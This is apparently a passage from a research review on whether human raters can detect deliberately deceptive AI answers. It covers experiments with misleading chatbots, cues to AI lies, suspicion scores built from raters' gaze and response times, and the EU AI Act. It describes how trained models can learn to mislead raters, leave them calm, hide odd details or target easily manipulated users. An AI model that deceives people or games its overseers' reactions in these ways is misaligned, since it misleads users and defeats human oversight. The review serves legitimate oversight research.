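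| Paid humans | 70% | 78% | 62% | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% | 1.37 | 1.18 |

With Claude, d' stayed the same. People became more willing to accept whatever Claude argued for, but no better at telling when it was wrong. If false arguments had sounded noticeably worse than true ones, people could have followed the true ones and resisted the false ones, and d' would have risen. The calculation is rough because it pools different people and questions, but it makes a strong cue in the text unlikely.

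People became a little warier. Their compliance with Claude's wrong suggestions fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with its right suggestions didn't fall significantly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people keep using the same model. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor by text, for up to five minutes each. In the first four chats, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

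The first two experiments used GPT-4.5, and in the fifth chat participants discussed a question they were unsure about. Without feedback, they adopted the model's answer 90% of the time when it had been right in all four earlier chats, and 89% of the time when it had been wrong in all four. When the researchers had revealed the correct answer after each chat, these figures were 95% and 61%.

In a third experiment, each participant's last chat was about the question they had most confidently answered correctly. A model that had been wrong four times still talked 48% of participants out of their correct answer when they got no feedback, and 21% when they did.

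Even people who learned that the model was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making errors or had been instructed to mislead them. In the first experiment, participants whose advisor had been wrong in all four earlier chats rated the two explanations about equally likely, with averages of 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructed deception on a 7-point scale.

Participants did resist false arguments slightly more than true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last chats from all four experiments, excluding those in which the model's track record could distort the comparison. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71% when they argued for the wrong one. That is a d' of about 0.32, or 56% accuracy, which is close to people's usual accuracy at detecting human lies. Some of this sensitivity came from what people already knew. The gap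 between the two persuasion rates was about 1 percentage point for people who were initially 50% confident in their own answer, and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a given answer was correct. In the first four rounds, without feedback, they switched to a right answer 25% of the time and to a wrong one 32% of the time. Among participants who discussed the question with the model, those figures were 81% and 48%. Conversation therefore made both right and wrong answers more persuasive, but it helped right answers more. People seem to have been convinced by good explanations rather than alarmed by lies.

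### Manipulation during an ordinary task

People usually consult a chatbot to get something done, not to judge whether it is misleading them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Ten of its 28 messages were meant to contain a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or a biased comparison. In one, it praised a hotel with worse reviews and a higher price than the alternative. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

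The tactics weren't hard to see for someone looking for them. Two of the researchers, with written definitions at hand, read a sample of 150 messages without knowing which ones were supposed to be manipulative. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 that were and in only 2 of the 99 that weren't, a d' of more than 3. Participants who had read definitions before they started still flagged only about 10% of the manipulative messages. They were planning a trip, and they probably missed the rest because their attention was on that task.

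In one version, an animated dog barked when software detected a manipulative tactic, and participants could dismiss the warning. They followed 54% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 72% in the group without warnings, but they didn't flag significantly more messages. The warning had already identified the problem, so they had little reason to flag it as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that people can act on knowledge they aren't aware of.

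*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) also found that few people remarked on hidden motives. After financial conversations with two versions of a manipulative agent, 13% and 29% of participants mentioned signs of hidden motives unprompted, compared with none for a neutral agent. Between 79% and 87% still considered the manipulative agents helpful.

### Does a language model's lie give anything away?

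Psychologists usually trace the cues in human lies to emotion, the mental effort of making up a story, and liars' attempts to control how they come across.

A person's face or voice may reveal guilt or fear, but someone reading a chatbot's answer has only the words. Human writers may not reveal much either. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues also had people act as advisors and randomly assigned them answers to argue for. These advisors persuaded others 50% of the time when they argued for the answer they had originally given, and 48% when they argued against it. If insincerity showed in their writing, they should have done clearly worse when arguing against their original answer. However, they had little to feel guilty or afraid about.

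Mental effort makes some human liars pause or leave out details. A model's finished text contains no pauses, and the wait for it also depends on its length, the difficulty of the question and server load. In the same experiment, the researchers delayed GPT-5's replies by a tenth of a second per character, so timing could not indicate whether a reply was honest.

A model's difficulty can still show in what it writes, because some false positions are hard to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and GPT-4.5 had to argue that it would reach half its day-10 size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. It conceded the point in 54% of these chats. GPT-5 later conceded in none of its 702 chats. Those chats didn't include the sourdough puzzle and several others, which the researchers had dropped, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false arguments even on the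 remaining questions. This cue may be disappearing as models improve.

Liars who try hard to seem honest can come across as stiff or rehearsed, but a language model's honest answers are just as polished as its false ones. False answers don't necessarily sound hesitant either. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared how strongly models committed to their answers with how likely they said those answers were to be true. Average commitment exceeded reported belief in every group of answers flagged as deceptive, and in none of the others. Readers can't see this gap because they see only the commitment. Confident wording can also help persuade people. Liu and colleagues found that Claude hedged less than human persuaders and used more words like "completely" and "totally", and that people complied more with persuaders who used such words.

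#### Voice agents

A voice agent's speech has tone, pace and pauses as well as words, but software generates all of them. In some agents, a language model writes the reply and a separate program reads it aloud. If that program receives only the text, its tone can't give listeners any clue to a lie that isn't already in the text.

Other agents use a single model to produce speech directly. Such a model learns from recordings of people, who sound slightly more uncertain when they lie, so it could sound hesitant when it makes false statements. But training could remove the hesitation if it rewards voices that listeners trust. The experiments with Claude, DeepSeek and the GPT models all used text, so they can't show which happens.

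### Cues that could survive

A false statement can be inconsistent with itself, with other statements or with the facts. Readers can notice some inconsistencies as they read, but others become apparent only when someone checks.

| Cue | Can a reader notice it without deliberate checking? |
|---|---|
| The answer contradicts itself | Often, if the conflicting parts are close together |
| The answer contradicts another answer or the model's own reasoning | Rarely; someone has to compare them |
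| The claim is implausible | Only if the reader knows the subject |
| The conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons | Sometimes |
| The answer is vague | Yes, but honest answers can be vague too |
| The answer leaves out something important | Only if the reader knows what belongs there |
| A source or quotation is invented | Rarely; someone has to look it up |

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested whether faulty logic makes AI explanations less convincing. They showed 1,192 people true and false statements with GPT-3's verdict and, in some conditions, its explanation. The honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so readers had little to react to in those features. When an explanation wrongly endorsed a false headline,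 people believed the headline less if the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. But faulty logic made no significant difference when the explanation wrongly rejected a true headline. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected against being misled.

The style of an argument can also be a clue. In Jones and colleagues' chats, the models used mathematics and general principles less often when they argued for wrong answers. A reader could notice this without knowing the right answer, but it would help only with questions that have a mathematical solution. Subtler deception is hard to identify even for people who study it closely. When two of the researchers marked which chats contained statements that were technically true but misleading, their agreement was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

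According to *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), theories of deception predict that written lies contain generalisations, ambiguity, few concrete details and few references to time. Language models may also use ambiguity to deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study by Milkowski and Weninger of models playing Among Us, a game in which some players must hide their role. The models mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. Missing detail is a less promising cue, because a model can easily invent details.

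Inconsistency between answers may be the most useful of these cues, but an overseer who reads only the model's original answer will miss it. In *Confidently Deceptive*, researchers showed models their own answers again in a fresh context and asked how likely the answers were to be true. Two of the models assigned average probabilities between 0.16 and 0.56 to answers flagged as deceptive, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers.

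Developers can also make checking easier. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. That share was lowest when the explanation gave both the strengths and weaknesses of the answer.

### Unease before anyone can name the error

Experienced raters might still react before they know what is wrong. A programmer may slow down at an awkward loop, or an editor at a quotation that seems too convenient. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study often began by looking for code that was likely to fail in unusual cases, probably because they had seen such code fail before. Long practice may also make raters uneasy before they can say why, and a rater with a three-minute limit might approve the output before working out what caused the unease.

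Jones and colleagues found possible evidence of this. In their second experiment, participants received no feedback and followed the always-wrong model as readily as the always-right one in the last chat. Yet they afterwards rated the always-wrong model as having been incorrect more often, with an average of 4.0 on a 7-point scale against 3.0 for the always-right model. The researchers suggest that participants may have had a latent awareness too weak to change their behaviour.

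They also offer the simpler explanation that participants, when rating the model, may have just remembered disagreeing with it. Participants had felt sure of their answers to the earlier questions and had rejected many of the model's false arguments about them. Any awareness was crude, since participants also gave the half-right model a 4.0, and they could report it when asked.

#### Confidence

A doubt too weak to change someone's answer might still lower their confidence. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after each chat. In the last chat of the second experiment, their confidence moved towards the model's answer by almost exactly the same amount whether it was true or false. They knew little about these questions, and nothing in the false arguments seems to have bothered them.

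The results were different for the first chat, which covered a question participants felt sure about. Across the first two experiments, false arguments shifted their confidence by about 24 points less than true ones did. Participants also changed their answers less often after false arguments (57% of the time) than after true ones (84%). Their doubt wasn't hidden, since it was strong enough to affect their decisions.

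Evidence from everyday chatbot use is more limited. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 13 cases in which ChatGPT's first answer was wrong. People's final answers agreed with that answer in nine cases, with an average confidence of 6.15, and disagreed in four, with an average of 5.61. Thirteen cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they show no sign of doubt in the people who were misled. Visible problems, such as broken links or ChatGPT changing its answer, did lower confidence.

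In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to an AI prediction made people more confident but not more accurate.

#### Hesitation and rereading

In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model and 540 seconds on programs from the original one. The trained model misled them more, so the extra 18 seconds could reflect suspicion. But its wrong programs were also harder to read, and evaluators wrote slightly more tests for its programs. In the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, so any hesitation would not have shown up in the times.

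*Is That Clear?* (2026) uses a better design for finding hesitation, recording reviewing time, evaluation time and confidence for 540 chatbot responses, 360 of which violated a constraint. However, participants couldn't move on from a response for the first 20 seconds, which would hide any difference among quick readers. A response can also violate a constraint without being deceptive.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's gaze as they read chatbot answers and found that they reached the end of short answers quickly, then reread them. When two answers appeared side by side, people also focused on different parts of the left and right answers. Researchers would therefore have to match true and false answers for length and layout before treating rereading as a sign of suspicion.

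No experiment seems to have measured people's implicit reactions to deliberate deception by an AI system. Two come close. Zhu and colleagues recorded brain activity while people read a model's errors, but nobody had instructed the model to mislead. Jones and colleagues instructed their models to mislead but recorded only what participants wrote, chose and rated.

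## What measuring raters' reactions would add to AI oversight

A developer can work out how informative a reaction would have to be to justify recording it, even without an experiment on deliberate AI deception. For example, a company's raters might read a language model's answers and approve or reject them. For each answer, the company could also record the rater's response time, stated confidence, gaze direction and skin conductance. Software would compare these readings with the rater's usual ones for answers of similar length and combine the differences into a suspicion score.

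The company could send approved answers with high suspicion scores to another reviewer. It could also use the scores in training, for example by giving less weight to approvals that came with signs of doubt. Researchers have already built most of the parts of such a system, though for other purposes.

### Systems that already learn from reactions

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained points for picking up passengers and lost points for hitting roadblocks or parked cars. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers trained software to infer which kind of event had happened from the viewers' facial expressions and head movements. In nine of ten live sessions with new viewers, a taxi that learned from their reactions outscored a randomly driven one.

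In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm using brain responses that occur when a person notices a mistake. A decoder estimated from EEG recordings how likely it was that the person had seen an error, and the arm earned more reward when that probability was low. By the end of training, the arm completed its task 39% of the time, compared with 54% when it was trained with a detailed hand-written reward and 0% when it was only rewarded for success and penalized for collisions. The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes in an earlier study, and nobody watched the simulated arm itself. The result therefore shows that a noisy error signal can be good enough for training, but not that raters would produce such a signal while watching live.

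In both systems, the viewer could see the mistake. A rater who believes a false answer hasn't noticed an error, so there is little reason to expect the same brain response. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues failed to distinguish errors that readers missed from correct text that they accepted.

The closest precedent for chatbots is *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, which used mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 online workers. Software using these data predicted which of two answers a worker preferred with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for software using only the text. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the most useful features from all the data, including the test data. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

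The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another model scored their answers out of 10. Training improved the scores by 0.12 points when the predictions used text alone and by 0.35 points when they also used mouse movements. Adding gaze reduced the improvement to 0.19 points, apparently because the webcam data were too noisy.

This system predicts which answers people like, and those answers may not be true. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they preferred. A rater who rereads a suspicious passage also spends longer on it, so the system could record suspicion as approval.

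#### What response times reveal

Other researchers interpret a slow choice as a sign of a weak preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) both use the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and the person chooses. Let v be how much more a rater values answer A than answer B. With the boundaries at +½ and −½, and noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time, the model implies:

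v = average choice / (2 × average response time)

Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. If the preference strength v is 4, the rater chooses A 98% of the time, and if v is 8, more than 99.9%. Those percentages are hard to tell apart in a small sample, but the rater decides about twice as fast when v is 8.

Real response times also depend on the person and the task, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by the same rater. In simulations, the method performed as well as the standard one with 61% to 83% as much data. The method was also tested on language models, but with agreement between raters instead of response times.

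Using raters' response times could make training more efficient without making the model more truthful. Raters can quickly and strongly prefer a convincing false answer, and a method that gives quick choices more weight would then reward that answer more.

### Confidence and signs of trustworthiness

AISI asks whether developers could improve alignment by weighting training signals by raters' stated confidence. They could give less weight to a rater's hesitant choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. AISI also asks whether three other methods that also need no sensors would help: pooling several raters' confidence-weighted answers, letting raters discuss an output first, and giving them more time.

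Eye tracking can partly predict how confident people will say they are in their choices. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people chose between pairs of AI-generated images. The number of times their eyes moved between the two images predicted with 66% accuracy whether they would report high confidence. Response time was 58% accurate, and always guessing the more common answer was 55% accurate.

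But participants reported their confidence with a single key press, which is much easier to collect than gaze. Eye tracking would be worth adding if it revealed doubts that people didn't report. This experiment couldn't test that, because it treated the reported confidence as the right answer.

AISI also notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features, such as a message's tone, confidence or crispness, even if they know little about the subject. It asks whether people could use similar signals to judge AI models in expert domains, possibly with the help of interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The experiments with persuasive models suggest that a finished text may contain few such signals. Interpretability tools could look for signs of deception that never reach the text and that measuring readers' reactions therefore could not reveal.

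### How much a second signal adds

Suppose the company combines a direct judgment with a d' of 0.20 and a reaction with a d' of 0.03, like the reaction times to flashed faces. Even if their errors are independent, the combined d' is √(0.20² + 0.03²), or 0.202. Accuracy rises from 53.98% to 54.03%, which is about one more correct verdict in every 2,200. Adding a second independent rater with a d' of 0.20 instead would raise accuracy to 55.6%. Because the squares of independent d' values add, it would take about 44 independent reactions with a d' of 0.03 to match the second rater.

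The tiny gain from the reaction depends on weighting it correctly, which here means in proportion to its d'. If the software weighted the reaction and the judgment equally, the combined d' would fall to 0.16 and accuracy to 53.2%, which is worse than the company would get by using the judgment alone.

### Why many raters can make the same mistake

Pooling many raters looks more promising, but it can't cancel errors they share. If each rater has the same d' and any two raters' errors have a correlation of r, then the average of n raters has:

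pooled d' = d' / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

The term (1 − r)/n is the noise that differs between raters, and it shrinks as the company adds more of them. The r is the noise they share, and it stays the same. For raters with a d' of 0.20, accuracy is:

| Number of raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% | 57% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 62% | 57% |

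With a correlation of only 0.1, no number of raters can do better than ten independent ones.

Some correlation between raters is almost inevitable because they all read the same words. An invented quotation from a plausible source will make an answer seem well supported to most of them. Training may increase the correlation because false answers earn the most reward when most raters approve them.

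Combining raters' reactions also helps less when the reactions are correlated. A hundred reactions, each with a d' of 0.03, would together give about 56% accuracy if they were independent, but only 52% if the correlation between them were 0.1.

The figures in the table apply to raters who give graded answers. If 100 independent raters could only vote yes or no, the majority would be right about 79% of the time instead of 84%. This difference is the best argument for AISI's proposal to use confidence, but it holds only if people's ratings reflect how strong their impressions are. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, graded ratings of honesty did no better than yes-or-no answers.

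To reduce the shared error, someone has to consult a source other than the output. For example, a reviewer who looks up the invented quotation no longer relies on how plausible it seems.

### Finding rare deception

Suppose that 1% of outputs are deceptive and that the suspicion score has a d' of 0.5, much higher than for typical judgments of human lies. With a neutral threshold, the score flags 60% of deceptive outputs and 40% of the others. Out of 10,000 outputs:

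- 100 are deceptive, and the score flags about 60 of them.
- 9,900 are not deceptive, and the score flags about 3,970 of them.

Only about 1.5% of the flagged outputs are deceptive. The company would have to check 4,000 outputs, and would still miss 40 deceptive ones.

A score can be more useful for deciding which outputs to check first. If the company can check only 500 of the 10,000 outputs, it can start with the most suspicious.

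| How the company chooses 500 outputs | Deceptive outputs among them |
|---|---|
| At random | 5 |
| By a reaction with a d' of 0.03 | 5.3 |
| By a graded judgment with a d' of 0.20 | 7.4 |
| By a reaction with a d' of 0.50 | 12.5 |
| By a graded judgment with a d' of 1.13 | 29 |

The last row uses the sensitivity of the experts who looked for planted errors in assessments of teaching videos. A reaction with a d' of 0.50 would more than double the number of deceptive outputs the company checks, which could be worthwhile even though most of the flags would be false alarms. No experiment has shown that raters' reactions to deceptive AI text are that informative.

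### What happens if the model learns from the reactions

The calculations so far assume that deceptive outputs keep causing the same reactions. Training could change that. Suppose that the company gives the model 1 point for an approved answer and subtracts 0.2 if the rater seems uneasy. Raters approve all four of these answers:

| Answer | Rater's reaction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| False, with an odd detail | Uneasy | 0.8 |
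| False, but smooth | Calm | 1.0 |
| True and reassuring | Calm | 1.0 |
| True, but bad news | Uneasy | 0.8 |

The reward doesn't favor true answers. The model gets a higher reward when it removes the odd detail from the false answer, and when it softens or leaves out the bad news. After enough training, raters would be calm whether or not the answers were true, so the suspicion score would no longer help distinguish true answers from false ones.

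Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when models were trained on ordinary approval. A rater's reaction that never affects the rating might still help detect deception after that kind of training, but not if the company adds the reaction to the reward.

The model might also learn whom it can mislead. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A model rewarded when raters stay calm could learn to target people who rarely show unease, if it could identify them from their messages.

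Using the score only to choose outputs for review weakens this incentive. An uneasy reaction then leads to a review, and the reward depends on what the reviewer finds. True but unwelcome news keeps its full reward, and the false answer with the odd detail loses its reward if the reviewer finds the error.

If the company trains the model on the results of its reviews, lies that leave raters calm still have some advantage, because they are less likely to be checked. The company can reduce this advantage by also checking a random sample of the outputs that raters approved calmly. It could go further by keeping the reactions and the reviews they trigger out of training, and using them only to evaluate the finished model. But if it keeps changing the model until the flags disappear, it is again selecting for answers that leave raters calm.

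### Consent and the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Raters may not realise how much they reveal. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* obtained workers' consent and did not store video, but warns that its results might encourage companies to track people without asking. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use recorded reactions to infer people's beliefs about sensitive topics or make messages more persuasive. They also point out that people may deliberately change their reactions if they know a system is learning from them. For example, a rater could learn to look calm to avoid extra questions.

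In the EU, raters' consent may not be enough to make measuring their reactions legal, because Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists only additions to Article 5, concerning sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The law firm Heuking (2026) also describes the changes as adding to the list of prohibited practices.

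The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban broadly. A workplace can be virtual, and contractors are protected as well as employees, so the ban would cover many people who rate AI outputs from home. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, which in the guidelines include eye movements, heartbeats, brain recordings and typing patterns. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, and the Commission says it should be interpreted narrowly, so a developer couldn't rely on it just by calling the measurements AI safety work.

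Whether the company's proposal is legal depends on what it infers from each measurement:

| What the company does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Asks raters how confident they are | No, because their answers are not biometric data |
| Tracks gaze to see which passages raters skipped | Probably not, if it infers no emotions |
| Infers unease from gaze, typing or skin conductance | Probably |
| Predicts from brain recordings whether an output is false, without labelling an emotion | Unclear |

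The entry on gaze follows a Commission example, in which a university may track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating but not anxiety. In the last case, the company could argue that it is assessing the output, not the rater's feelings. But the Commission says that nobody should get around the ban by relabelling emotions as attitudes, and a regulator might see a "suspicion score" as a similar relabelling. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function.

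Research has more freedom because the Act exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory could probably test the idea with volunteers, subject to data protection law and ethical standards. A company that routinely monitored its paid raters would find it harder to describe this as research. It might cite a separate exemption for developing AI systems before their release, but that seems to cover work on the language model more clearly than the use of a finished emotion sensor on staff.

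The Commission would also allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. That might permit teaching raters to notice their own bodily reactions, as ten Brinke, Lee and Carney did.

Measuring customers' reactions instead of workers' would avoid the EU AI Act's workplace ban. But the Act classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, and the law firm Paul Weiss says the duties for such systems begin on 2 December 2027.

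Data protection law also applies. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. Raters who depend on the work are in a similar position and may not feel free to refuse a sensor.

### Costs compared with fact-checking and AI-assisted review

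The company can compare sensors with fact-checking by counting how many checks the sensors save. If reviewers use a reaction with a d' of 0.50 to choose 500 outputs to check, they will reach 12.5 deceptive ones on average. They would need 1,250 checks to reach as many by choosing at random, so using the reaction saves 750 checks. To get that benefit, the company has to record reactions to all 10,000 outputs. If a thorough check costs $10, recording is worthwhile only if it costs less than 75 cents per output.

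A reaction with a d' of 0.03 is worth at most about 3 cents per output, and its actual value is lower because raters already provide a judgment. If the company already ranks outputs by a graded judgment with a d' of 0.20, adding the reaction saves only about three checks per 10,000 outputs, so it is worth about a third of a cent per output. Mouse movements and response times might cost that little to collect, but laboratory eye trackers and EEG caps cost more.

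The company also has to find out whether raters' reactions distinguish deceptive outputs from others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d' of 0.03, it would need about 17,000 deceptive outputs and 17,000 others, with one independent reading for each. For a d' of 0.50, about 63 of each would be enough. A small pilot could therefore rule out a strong reaction, but confirming a weak one would require tens of thousands of outputs that someone had already checked for deception.

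Fact-checking costs more per output, but it can provide information that none of the raters had. A reviewer who runs the code or opens the cited source can find a specific error and explain it. The company can then use the correction in training.

AI-assisted review could make these checks easier. For every output, an AI assistant can compare the answer with the model's other answers, look up its sources or write tests for its code, all without recording the rater. AISI asks whether people would ignore such help or follow it uncritically. An assistant can also share the model's blind spots, and copies of one assistant will tend to make the same mistakes. The pooling formula applies to them too, so the company would probably gain more from one assistant that runs the code than from ten that only read it.
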